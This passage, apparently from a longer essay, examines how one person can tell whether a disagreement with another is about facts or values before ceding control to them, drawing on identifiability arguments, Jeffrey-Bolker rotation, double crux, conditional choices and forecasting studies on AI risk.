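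Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible division is also more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes. These arguments are not very strong, because they show that the sensible division is complicated, not that a shorter program would generate the same behaviour. People do act partly because they want things, so the shortest program for Ben's behaviour might well represent his wants. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, where the true laws and starting conditions are also complicated, yet physicists still rely on simplicity to find them. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on the conjecture, though "comparable" means that simplicity could still slightly favour one of the two.

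In practice, people judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason. They call these *normative assumptions*, and observation alone cannot supply them. Ada can reasonably assume that Ben, like most people, usually takes sensible steps towards what he wants. That rules out the Ben who tries to do harm and does good only because he fails. She would have less basis for the assumption if Ben were an AI system whose mind might be quite unlike a person's. Even for a human Ben, the assumption doesn't rule out the twin, who reasons perfectly well.

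### Whether there is a fact to find

All this assumes that Ben has a real belief about the plan, separate from his values, that his choices don't reveal. Some philosophers doubt that. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, treats a person's values as whatever a theorist must posit to make sense of their choices, whether or not those values correspond to anything in their head. If beliefs were like that too, Ben and his twin would be two descriptions of the same man. Realists about belief hold that probabilities are psychologically real and help cause a person's preferences, as the draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory* explains. Ada has to agree with the realists at least this far, because she wants to know how Ben would act in situations his past choices don't cover.

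A more radical view is that probability itself partly measures how much someone cares. The mathematics behind this view is called Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Abram Demski explains it in a forum post, *Probability is real and value is complex*, and credits the geometric version to Scott Garrabrant.

In Jeffrey's decision theory, a person ranks events, including their own acts, by how good they would expect things to be if the event happened. Each event *E* has a probability *P*(*E*), an expected utility *V*(*E*), and a product *Q*(*E*) = *P*(*E*) × *V*(*E*). When two events cannot both happen, adding their *P*s and adding their *Q*s gives the *P* and *Q* of "one or the other". We can draw each event as an arrow that goes *P* units across and *Q* units up, and placing the arrows of two exclusive events end to end gives the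 arrow for "one or the other". The slope of an arrow is *Q*/*P*, which equals *V*, so the person prefers events whose arrows have greater slopes.

If you turn the whole drawing by a small angle, every arrow turns by the same amount, so the steepest arrow is still the steepest and the preferences stay the same. But each arrow now goes a different distance across and up, so every event has a new probability and a new utility.

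In Demski's example, you must take the left path or the right path, and you are equally likely to be in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). You also start out unsure which path you will take, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. Turning the arrows anticlockwise by 30 degrees, and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100%, gives these figures:

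| Event | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |

Before, going left was worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so you still go left, even though your beliefs have changed a great deal. You used to think your choice of path had nothing to do with which world you were in. Now you give Left World a probability of 25% if you go left and 69% if you go right.

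The twin's beliefs about the plan differ from Ben's, but both treat the state of the world as independent of what they choose. After a rotation, a person may no longer treat it as independent. Some rotation is always possible unless the person regards some events as arbitrarily good and others as arbitrarily bad. Savage's axioms rule out rotation, though Demski thinks this is cheating. He concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined", and that it is more natural to think of probabilities as a "caring measure", which expresses how much someone cares about what happens in each possible world.

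Readers of the post were divided. One called the rotation a cool mathematical trick and asked why it should be anything more. Another objected that if you start with only preferences, you have no reason to call the horizontal axis "probability". A third preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from conditions on consistent belief before bringing in utility. These are good objections if people have beliefs that are more than patterns in their preferences. The rotation shows that preferences alone don't determine what someone believes, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what they believe.

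Wei Dai reached a similar view through a different argument in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He starts with the probabilities someone should hold before observing anything. These are supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular set of numbers seems to contain information, and nobody can say where it came from. Dai therefore leans towards the idea that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities measure how much a person cares about each. On this view, an arbitrary choice of probabilities is less of a problem, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

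A commenter replied that the difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be one of taste, and asked why people shouldn't simply care about the worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people cannot choose what they care about in this way, just as they cannot make themselves happy by deciding to assign infinite utility to everything. He suggested that if someone proved to you that every possible world was real, and you still wouldn't start spending all your money on lottery tickets, you may already care more about simple, orderly worlds. The commenter was not fully persuaded, and remembered that wishful thinking hadn't worked when he tried it as a younger man.

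Ada doesn't need to settle this. Even on Dai's view, she and Ben could start with the same weights and differ because Ben has seen evidence that she has not. That is still a belief difference, and it gives her the usual reason to cede control. Dai's view changes her verdict only if they have seen the same evidence, reasoned about it equally well, and still disagree. Dai would then say they care about different worlds. On the ordinary view they have different beliefs, but Ada still has no particular reason to think Ben's are better.

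### Whether evidence can separate them

The natural reply to all of these arguments is that beliefs should change with the evidence, but values need not. If Ben learns that three similar plans have failed, he should think the plan is less likely to succeed, but he has no reason to care less about distant people.

A commenter on the post about April and Autumn gave an example of why people can't simply swap beliefs for values. A founder thinks her company has a 10% chance of making $9 billion, but she would feel better believing it had a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Her expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. She then gets good news that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail. Her 10% should rise to about 18%, which raises her expected profit to $1.64 billion. If she had adopted the more comfortable belief, her 90% would rise only to about 95%, for an expected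 profit of $0.95 billion. To expect $1.64 billion from a $1 billion success, she would need a probability of 164%.

This works because the founder changed only the value of success, not the value of her other options, such as taking a job. The twin has adjusted all his values, so new evidence does not expose him. Suppose the foundation receives a discouraging report that is three times as likely if the risky plan would fail. Belief-only Ben lowers his probability of success from 0.8 to 0.57. He then values the risky plan at 35.7 and switches to the safe plan, which he values at 40. His twin lowers his probability from 0.5 to 0.25, values the risky plan at 25 and the safe plan at 28, and switches too. They would make the same choice whatever the report contained, because Bayes' theorem multiplies both sets of probabilities by the same factors and *m*′ still cancels.

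Ada can tell the two men apart only if she observes something besides their choices. If both are honest about their probabilities, belief-only Ben will say 0.57 and his twin 0.25. They would also have made different predictions about the report. If such reports are discouraging 20% of the time when a plan would work and 60% of the time when it would not, Ben gives a discouraging report a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 28%, and his twin gives it 40%. Over many reports, Ada could see whose predictions were closer.

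Another difficulty is that evidence can guide how people revise their probabilities, but not which ones they start with. David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi doesn't want to dismiss this as a matter of taste. The usual answer is to start by favouring simpler hypotheses. But simplicity depends on the language used, as Cross and colleagues noted for values, and in some contrived language "Bigfoot is next door" is very simple. With unlimited evidence the choice of language would stop mattering, but Matolcsi has only limited evidence when deciding whether to open the door.

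So the reply works best for questions with plenty of evidence, such as whether familiar vaccination programmes reach their targets. It is much weaker for untried plans, or for predictions about what will happen centuries after someone takes permanent control. Ben and Ada could still disagree on such questions even if both responded properly to all the evidence they will ever see.

### Data that could break the tie

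If Ada asks Ben whether the plan is a good idea, his yes or no will again mix his beliefs with his values. Winsberg gives the example of someone who asks an expert whether there is time to cross the road before a truck arrives. To say yes, the expert must estimate when the truck will arrive and judge how bad it would be if the person were hit. Winsberg thinks beliefs and values are distinct in principle but nearly impossible to separate in practice, even in one's own mind. Ada therefore needs questions that hold either beliefs or values fixed.

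Ada can ask Ben what he would choose if the odds were even. Belief-only Ben would take the safe plan, because he would then value the risky one at 25. His twin and value-different Ben would both still take the risky one. Economists have proposed *conditional choices* like these as a solution to the identification problem since at least the 1980s. Tsakas considers them cumbersome because they are hypothetical. Ben would be telling Ada what he would do in a situation he doesn't believe he is in, and he could say whatever suited him.

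In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze proposed a related approach, which looks at what people do when they can influence which state comes about. Suppose a safeguard would raise the risky plan's chance of success by ten percentage points. It would be worth 0.1 × (100 + 50) = 15 to belief-only Ben and 0.1 × (160 + 20) = 18 to his twin. These figures depend on how much better success would be than failure for each of them, not on how likely each thought success was to begin with. Ada could therefore learn about Ben's values from what he would give up for the safeguard, provided they agree on how much it would help.

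Ada can instead try to learn Ben's probabilities without involving his stake in the plan. Betting is the usual method, but a prize may be worth more in one state than in another. Matolcsi's example is a bet on hyperinflation, where ten dollars would buy very little if you won. He suggests imagining a prize whose value doesn't depend on events here, such as a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. That might work for Ada, but if Ben gives no weight to distant people, he would not want the planet, so she would have to know his values before she could interpret his bet. Tsakas instead proposes asking about something in which the person has no stake once the main outcome is known, and inferring the belief about the outcome from the answers.

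Ben's reactions to evidence can also help if Ada records his predictions and how his stated probabilities changed, as well as his choices. Tsakas describes a method, published by Jay Lu in 2019, that gives people different information and recovers their beliefs from the resulting pattern of choices. It may require many choices because it depends on how often people choose each option. Ada can observe only a few decisions before she must answer Ben, so she will have to get more of her evidence by talking to him.

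## Looking for the shared crux in conversation

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit that teaches reasoning skills at workshops, has a method called *double crux* for finding out in conversation what a disagreement rests on. A claim is a *crux* for you if changing your mind about it would change your conclusion. A double crux is a claim that is a crux for both parties and on which they hold opposite views. CFAR teaches the method as a way to resolve disagreements, but Ada could use it to find out whether her disagreement with Ben is factual.

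### The procedure

Duncan Sabien, one of the method's developers, explains it in *Double Crux — A Strategy for Mutual Understanding* with an argument about school uniforms. You think pupils should wear them and your friend disagrees. Together you look for a second statement, B, that you believe and your friend doesn't. Learning that B is false would have to change your mind about uniforms, and learning that it is true would have to change your friend's. B might be "uniforms stop pupils from judging one another by how rich they look".

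Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, divides the search into five steps:

1. *Find a disagreement.* One person may believe what the other denies, or they may only differ in confidence, with one at 60% and the other at 90%.
2. *Make it concrete.* Define the terms and choose a test case. It is easier to discuss whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday than whether you should be more outgoing.
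3. *Look for double cruxes.* Each person lists their own cruxes, and they compare the lists. They can also search together, by telling each other what it would take to make them stop believing something.
4. *Check that the crux is real.* Each person imagines that the crux has gone against them and notices whether they still hesitate to change their conclusion.
5. *Repeat.* If the crux is itself hard to check, look for a crux of the crux, and continue until you reach something you can look up or test.

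The second step would help with Ben's "It will probably work". Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that they meant probabilities from 20% to 80%.

Sabien counts the conversation as a success if the two people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about uniforms. For example, they might both accept that "if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if they don't, schools shouldn't". Ada should care more about these statements than about who turns out to be right, because she can learn from them which facts would change Ben's mind.

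### Good faith

Sabien lists four prerequisites. Each person must be able to think that they might be the one who is wrong, assume good faith, believe that well-defined questions have true answers, and be curious about the other's view. The assumption of good faith causes trouble for Ada. It means assuming, unless there is clear evidence otherwise, that the other person has good motives and is trying to make the world better.

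Sabien defends the assumption of good faith with a bag of marbles, 70% black and 30% white. The best guess for every draw is black, though many people asked to predict the next ten draws include a few whites. Always guessing black is right 70% of the time, while guessing white at random in 30% of cases is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. He argues that you will likewise misjudge the fewest people if you presume good faith in everyone.

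This argument treats all mistakes as equally bad. If Ada were 70% sure that Ben shares her values, that would be her best guess, but the 30% chance that he doesn't is far above the roughly 1% she could accept before giving him permanent control. The handbook also argues that if two people are both moral and intelligent, their disagreement must come from different underlying beliefs. That assumes what Ada is trying to find out. She can still adopt good faith as a working assumption. If it is correct, she and Ben should find a factual crux if they look hard enough, so repeated failure to find one is a reason to doubt it.

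Sabien also warns that if someone already sees you as the enemy, asking for their underlying reasons "sounds like a trap". Ben has some reason to hear Ada's questions that way, because he knows she will use his answers to decide whether to give him control.

### What the cruxes reveal

Suppose the risky plan depends on whether the region's clinics have enough nurses. Everyone agrees that the plan has an 85% chance of success with enough nurses and a 45% chance without. Ada thinks there is only a 1/8 chance that the clinics have enough, so she gives the plan a 50% chance overall. Belief-only Ben thinks there is a 7/8 chance, so he gives the plan 80%.

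Ada asks Ben, who differs from her only in belief, why he expects the risky plan to work. "Because the clinics have the nurses," he says. "I visited most of them last year." She asks what he would do if the staff lists showed otherwise. "I'd take the safe plan," he says. "Without nurses, the risky one is more likely to fail than work, and people get hurt when it fails." Ada tells him she would back the risky plan if the nurses were there, and they send for the lists.

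They have found a double crux. Under their shared values, the risky plan is worth 77.5 with enough nurses and 17.5 without enough, and the safe plan is worth 40 either way.

The Ben whose values differ from Ada's gives the same first answer, "Because the clinics have the nurses." The lists arrive and show that they don't. "All right," he says, "but the health ministry will lend us some." Ada shows him a letter in which the ministry refuses. He replies, "Even so, a foundation like ours has to be willing to try something big." When she asks what result would convince him that trying had been a mistake, he says, "I don't think you can measure that."

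The nurses were never a crux for this Ben. He gives no weight to the distant harm, so he values the plan at 85 with them and 45 without, and prefers it to the safe plan either way. Ada has grounds to suspect a value difference because Ben replaced each reason he lost with another, and because he ended with a claim that no observation could support or refute. Sabien allows for the first when he says that someone whose reasons are refuted may discover "other unstated reasons" for their belief.

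If Ben changes his conclusion, Ada learns that the fact mattered to him, but not that he weighs outcomes as she does. Suppose the plan had only a 10% chance without nurses. Value-different Ben would then value it at 10, give it up and look like an ally. She could improve the test by choosing the probability herself and asking what he would do. The twin makes all the same choices as belief-only Ben, but from different beliefs and values, so he would also give up the plan in the original case.

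Suppose 70% of people who share Ada's values would change their conclusion after losing a crux they had named, and 30% of people with different values would. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. If the man she is talking to changes his conclusion, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and her probability of a value difference falls from 20% to about 10%. If he keeps his conclusion and names another crux, it rises to about 37%. She would need four independent changes of conclusion to reach the ratio of 25 that permanent control requires, and four cruxes from one conversation with one man are hardly independent.

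### Why an ally may look evasive

Many beliefs have no single crux. Sabien describes people who have something like eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough. An honest Ben who believed in the plan on that basis would change his mind only after losing four reasons. Until then he would look just like the Ben who keeps inventing reasons. Sabien's advice to write down cruxes separately before comparing them helps here. If Ben lists his eight reasons at the start and says how many he could lose and still believe in the plan, Ada can be more suspicious of a ninth that appears when the list runs out.

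Experts can also seem evasive when they aren't. Someone who has run health programmes for twenty years may be good at recognising which ones will work but struggle to explain how they can tell. Sabien observes that some people can't break down their position, and suggests that when "why?" gets no useful answer, they should try describing what they expect to happen. Ben might not be able to say why he trusts the clinics, but he could say what he expects them to report after a month. His difficulty explaining himself is awkward for Ada, because knowledge he can't put into words is one of the better reasons for ceding control to him.

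If neither party knows the subject, they may settle on a crux that has little to do with it. A reader of Sabien's chapter recalled talking with people who practise crux-finding about something like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly. None of them knew medicine, and they searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have been reading about surgery.

People also misreport their own reasons, often sincerely. Nobody can rerun Ben's reasoning to see what it depends on, but researchers can run a language model many times on the same question. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a small model forecast 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, nine times each. They compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the two disagreed. They also gave the model the scouting reports that the forecasts would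 use and asked it to name such questions in advance. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one of the questions it named was whether free throws would be decisive. Its forecasts actually differed on, among other things, how often Iowa State had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game.

The researchers then grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted the groups that contained both a question the model had named in advance and one found in the forecasts. On average, 13% of groups contained both. When the researchers kept the groups but shuffled the questions' labels at random, 39% did, so the model's predictions matched worse than chance. The model was also at most marginally better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than those of another model.

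This is only a hint about Ben, because the result comes from a small language model. Reber and colleagues count every crux equally, however much it would have changed the forecast, and they are confident in the direction of the result but not its size. Unlike CFAR, they don't count a belief as a crux if all nine forecasts share it, even if giving it up would reverse the model's forecast. Still, cruxes drawn from a single finished forecast came closer to the shuffled baseline, at 19% against 25%. Ada might therefore learn more from the memos Ben wrote while working on earlier plans than from asking him what would change his mind.

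An insincere Ben can name a crux that nobody can check in time. He might say that everything depends on whether the government will still be funding the clinics in twenty years. That question is factual and relevant, and he risks nothing by raising it. Ada can ask for a related claim that they could check this year, though an honest Ben may not have one, since the merits of a long-term plan can depend on the distant future. Because Ben could be deliberately hiding his values, Ada has reason to limit what she cedes, however well the conversation goes.

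Two people can agree on a false crux out of politeness. One critic of the method imagined an argument about spanking children in which both sides agree to settle it by checking whether spanking lowers the children's later earnings, although neither side's view depends on earnings. They should catch this at CFAR's fourth step if both carry it out honestly.

### Value differences inside organisations

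Companies face a version of Ada's problem, because colleagues who all say they want the best product may want different things for themselves. In a forum discussion of double crux, one participant imagined a very young and a very old colleague who trace their design dispute to whether short-term or long-term revenue matters more. Another imagined Carl, who wants to build a widget with a technique he invented, while Damien prefers a different one. Carl's crux is that using his technique will make him look good and get him promoted.

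The participants suggested that Carl and Damien could use double crux on the factual part of their dispute, such as which widget will have fewer faults, while the company dealt with Carl's ambition separately. It might hire people who believe in its mission, or arrange for Carl to gain more from the company's success than from looking clever. The participants expected this to get harder as the company grew, partly because outsiders might still reward Carl for a good story about how his technique saved the day.

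One of them thought that double crux would at least uncover Carl's crux if everyone took part in good faith, but Carl isn't doing that if he is hiding his ambition. The method has a better chance if he has never asked himself why he likes his own technique. When he learns that Damien's widget has fewer faults and notices that he still wants to build his own, he may realise what he was after and admit it. So double crux is more likely to help Ada if Ben has deceived himself than if he is trying to deceive her.

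### Evidence that the method works

The evidence for double crux is mainly testimony. In his handbook chapter, Sabien calls the method preliminary and says it "has yet to receive formal study". No controlled trial appears to have compared people who use it with people who argue as usual, or tested whether people can use it to tell a value difference from a factual one.

A defender of double crux cited the many people who say it works, including CFAR's thousand or so alumni. A sceptic replied that plenty of smart people, some with medical degrees, endorse homeopathy. The sceptic also argued that double crux is rarely useful, because most disagreements are either easy enough to settle by looking up the answer or too hard for any crux to settle, often because values differ. This objection is stronger against using double crux to end disputes than against using it to diagnose them. If value disputes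 seldom yield an honest double crux, then failing to find one gives Ada some evidence that her dispute is about values.

Sympathetic writers also report practical problems. The forum post *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* says the technique has not spread beyond circles close to CFAR and seems hard to practise. Another post, *Keep your beliefs cruxy and your frames explicit*, warns that some disagreements take hours to resolve and others years. Ada may have to answer Ben before they resolve theirs.

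*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure for two AI systems that have given different answers to a question. After each exchange, each system identifies a crux, revises its probabilities, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The paper compares this with a debate in which neither system may change its answer. This comparison can test whether looking for cruxes leads to correct answers, but not whether cruxes expose a difference in aims, because the procedure gives both systems the same aim.

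### The roots of a public dispute

Optimists and pessimists about AI presumably both want it to benefit humanity, but they disagree about whether it could cause human extinction. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find where the two sides' arguments diverge. They collected 463 transcripts of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features hours-long interviews with researchers, executives and others. Two language models separately broke each guest's opinions about AI into chains of premises, and a third combined their results.

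The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (what is or was the case), forecast (what will happen), causal (what causes what), definitional (what a term means) and moral (what is good or bad). They also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. Truong and colleagues then paired each of 26 optimistic conclusions about extinction with each of 43 pessimistic ones. In the 1,072 pairs that really disagreed, the models looked for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another.

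| Type of premise | Share of root divergences | Share expected from how common the type was |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

On AI and employment, where there were only 39 disagreeing pairs, 59% of the roots were causal and none were moral. Truong and colleagues conclude that the extinction dispute is mostly about whether people can design and control advanced AI or it will develop in ways nobody can anticipate. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that people can control an AI system's behaviour through its design, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling superintelligence is impossible.

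A root divergence resembles a crux, but nobody asked LeCun or Yampolskiy whether giving up the disputed premise would change his mind. The method assumes that speakers try to be coherent, but not that they are sincere, so it would count a hidden value difference as a causal or factual disagreement because the speaker presents it that way.

The speakers also left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, they supplied "Humanity being destroyed is bad", which hardly any guest would deny. People can agree on that and still disagree about how much risk of extinction is worth taking for a cure for cancer. If Ben gave distant people half the weight Ada does, he would still sincerely agree that harming them is bad, so this method could easily miss his moral disagreement with Ada.

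Truong and colleagues mention earlier work by Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), who found that language models could diagnose the source of a conflict from a short description nearly as well as people, but tended to blame causal beliefs too often. The same error here would inflate the main result. The 1,072 pairs also come from only 69 conclusions, each used dozens of times, and the guests of one podcast are not a random sample of any wider population.

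They judge that evidence can do little to settle some of the causal disagreements, such as whether the danger lies in human misuse or in advanced AI itself. If they are right, two people who want the same outcome can still end up at a claim that no observation bears on, which complicates Ada's reading of Ben. She should treat reaching such a claim as a weaker sign of a value difference when the claim is about how the world works than when it is about what someone ought to do, as in "a foundation like ours has to be willing to try something big".

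The study gives her some reason to think that disputes like hers often start from beliefs. But she shouldn't take its 1% as her starting probability that Ben's values differ from hers. That would bring her almost to the limit for permanent control before she had asked him anything, based on arguments whose sincerity nobody had checked.

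## Asking for conditional forecasts and conditional choices

Truong and colleagues had to work with what podcast guests had already said, but Ada can question Ben directly. To learn what his confidence in the plan rests on, she can ask him for *conditional forecasts*, the probabilities he gives to an outcome assuming some other event occurs. She can also ask for conditional choices, such as what he would do if the odds were even. Because the question fixes the odds, his answer no longer depends on his confidence in the plan and mostly reflects his values.

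### The procedure

Ada and Ben could go through these steps in an afternoon:

1. *List the outcomes.* They describe what could happen under each plan in terms they both accept. Each adds anything else they care about, including the foundation's reputation.
2. *Write down probabilities.* Each privately says how likely every outcome is under each plan.
3. *Write down values separately.* They agree on two reference points, say 0 if the foundation does nothing and 100 if the risky plan succeeds, and each places the other outcomes on that scale. They treat each outcome as though it had already happened, so that nobody marks one down for being unlikely.
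4. *Exchange probabilities.* Each says which plan they would choose if the other's probabilities were correct.

Ben should write his answers before he sees Ada's, or he could simply copy her values.

If Ben differs from Ada only in belief, he writes a probability of 0.8 for success and a value of −50 for failure. He would choose the safe plan if he accepted Ada's probability of 0.5, and she would choose the risky plan if she accepted his 0.8. Changing only the probability changes each person's plan, so the probability decides this choice.

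Even if Ben gives the distant harm no weight, he may still write 0.8 and −50, perhaps because he has persuaded himself of the 0.8 and thinks he ought to care about people far away. But if he then says he would take the risky plan even at 0.5, his choice contradicts his stated values, and revealing such contradictions is the main reason to ask for choices as well.

### The diagnostic range

Even odds happen to be a good question for these two men, but many other probabilities would tell Ada nothing. Suppose someone counts the harm of failure as *h* units and grants a probability *q* of success. They prefer the risky plan when

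$100q - h(1-q) > 40, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{40+h}{100+h}$

| Who is choosing | Value of failure | Takes the risky plan above |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, or belief-only Ben | −50 | 0.60 |
| A Ben who gives the harm half its weight | −25 | 0.52 |
| Value-different Ben | 0 | 0.40 |

Ben would take the safe plan at 0.3 and the risky one at 0.8, whether his disagreement comes only from different beliefs or from different values. His answers to those questions therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, however honest he is. Only questions between 0.4 and 0.6 can distinguish the two explanations. This is the *diagnostic range*, the probabilities at which an ally with shared values and someone with different values would choose differently.

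Asking about the nurses worked in conversation because the plan's 45% chance of success without them is inside the range, while the alternative figure of 10% is outside it.

Ben's real opinion of the plan doesn't affect his conditional choices. If he shares Ada's values, he switches at 0.6, whether he privately thinks the chance is 0.65 or 0.95. Conditional choices can therefore expose the twin, because he matches belief-only Ben only while each man acts on his own beliefs.

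Ada could also ask Ben for his switching point, the probability at which he would change plans. If he says *t*, she can work out how much harm he sees in failure:

$h = \frac{100t - 40}{1 - t}$

An answer of 0.5 means that he values failure at −20. But small errors in the answer have a large effect on the inferred value. An ally who says 0.58 instead of 0.6 appears to value failure at −43.

A switching point also doesn't show which value differs. Suppose Ben counts the distant harm in full but adds 20 units for the satisfaction of trying something big. He would switch at 0.47, the same point as if he didn't care about boldness and gave the distant harm a quarter of its weight. Ada can tell these two cases apart by asking about a plan whose failure would do twice as much distant harm. Ben would then switch at 0.6 if he values boldness and at 0.52 if he discounts the harm. Ada herself would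 switch at 0.7.

Honest people can fail this test because they won't accept the supposition. Ben may say "but I've visited the clinics" and choose as though the probability were still 0.8. Describing a similar plan in a region he knows nothing about may help, because he has no opinion there to set aside. A dishonest Ben can pass more easily if he knows Ada's values, because he can work out that an ally would say 0.6. Ada should ask before she reveals her own numbers, and vary the figures enough that he can't prepare his answers. Whether she can give him a reason to answer truthfully is a separate problem.

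Suppose that 85% of allies would choose the safe plan at even odds, and that 40% of people with different values would also choose it because they guess what Ada wants to hear. These rates are invented. An ally would then be about 2.1 times as likely to give the safe answer as someone with different values, so hearing it from Ben would lower Ada's probability of a value difference from 20% to about 11%. Asking Ben again at 0.55 would add little, because if he guessed correctly the first time, he would probably do so again.

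### A factual dispute between people with different values

The exchange of probabilities can miss a real value difference. Suppose Ben gives success a probability of 0.7 and values failure at −30. He is more optimistic than Ada and also cares less about the distant harm. The risky plan is worth the following amounts, depending on whose beliefs and values they use:

| | Failure valued at −50 (Ada) | Failure valued at −30 (Ben) |
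|---|---|---|
| Probability of success 0.5 (Ada) | 25 | 35 |
| Probability of success 0.7 (Ben) | 55 | 61 |

The safe plan is worth 40. With Ben's beliefs and her own values, Ada would value the risky plan at 55 and choose it. With his values and her own beliefs, she would value it at 35 and stay with the safe plan. Their dispute over this plan is therefore factual. If they exchange probabilities, Ben takes the safe plan at 0.5 and Ada takes the risky plan at 0.7, just as two people with identical values would.

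But Ben switches at about 0.54 and Ada at 0.6. Suppose both see new staffing figures and conclude that the chance is 0.57. Ada now values the risky plan at 35.5 and Ben values it at 44.1, so they still disagree though no factual question remains. They missed this when they exchanged probabilities because neither 0.5 nor 0.7 lies between their switching points. Ada should therefore also ask about probabilities that neither of them believes, especially ones just below her own switching point, where small differences in value show up.

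How much Ada could lose from the difference depends on the stakes as well as the width of the range. The worst probability for her is just above 0.54, where Ben would take a risky plan worth about 31 to her instead of the safe plan worth 40. Suppose the foundation considers another plan whose failure would do ten times the harm, so that Ada values failure at −500 and Ben values it at −300. Ada would take that plan only if its probability of success were above 0.90, while Ben would take it above 0.85. That range is narrower, but near the bottom of it Ben would choose a plan worth about 10 to Ada instead of 40. If Ben wants control of everything the foundation does, Ada needs to ask about plans like that one too.

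The percentage of such a dispute that is factual depends on whether you adjust for beliefs or values first. Ada values the risky plan at 25 and Ben values it at 61, a gap of 36. If she adopts his beliefs first, her valuation rises to 55, so belief accounts for 30 of the 36. If she adopts his values first, it rises to 35, and his beliefs then add only 26. The order matters because their valuations of failure differ by 20 units, and this difference is weighted by the chance of failure. It contributes 10 units at Ada's estimate of 50%, but 6 at Ben's estimate of 30%.

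Nothing about the dispute makes one order correct. Ada could average the two and credit 28 to belief, but that would be a convention. Even if she settled on a percentage, she still wouldn't know whether to cede control. That depends on where she and Ben would choose differently and how much she would lose in those cases.

### Which facts are worth looking up

If the dispute does seem factual, Ada still has to decide which facts to check. A question is more useful if it has a reasonably likely answer that would change someone's mind a lot. Its *value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief, which combines the likelihood of each answer with the size of its effect.

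Ada thinks there is a 1/8 chance that the staff lists will show enough nurses and raise her 50% by 35 points, and a 7/8 chance that they will lower it by 5. Her average change, ignoring direction, is 35/8 + 35/8 = 8.75 points. Belief-only Ben starts at 80%. He thinks there is a 7/8 chance that the lists will confirm his view and raise his estimate by 5 points, and a 1/8 chance that they will lower it by 35, so his average change is also 8.75 points.

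*Value of discrimination* measures how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. Ada and belief-only Ben are 30 points apart. Seeing the lists will close that gap completely, whatever they show, because Ada and Ben disagree about whether the nurses are there but not about what the nurses would mean for the plan.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use both measures, but on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They also express each result as a percentage of the maximum, which is what a person would gain from an oracle who simply revealed the final outcome. Their worked examples match the expected fall in *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty:

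$H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$

On this scale the staff lists are worth about 5.5% of the maximum to Ada and 9% to Ben, although they would end the dispute. Both would still be unsure whether the plan will work, but they would no longer disagree about it. A very good crux can therefore have only a modest value of information.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and Karger's group at the Forecasting Research Institute tested these ideas on people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They used *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

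The study had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were *superforecasters* (generalists with a strong record of predicting events) and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

The definition of catastrophe covered two cases: humanity goes extinct, or for at least a million years its population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year. It avoided words like "bad" or "unacceptable". Ada needs this kind of description in her first step because people can give a probability for the outcome without first agreeing on how terrible it would be.

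Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each summarised the other's position. Together with the researchers, they proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used those two figures and the participant's overall forecast to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

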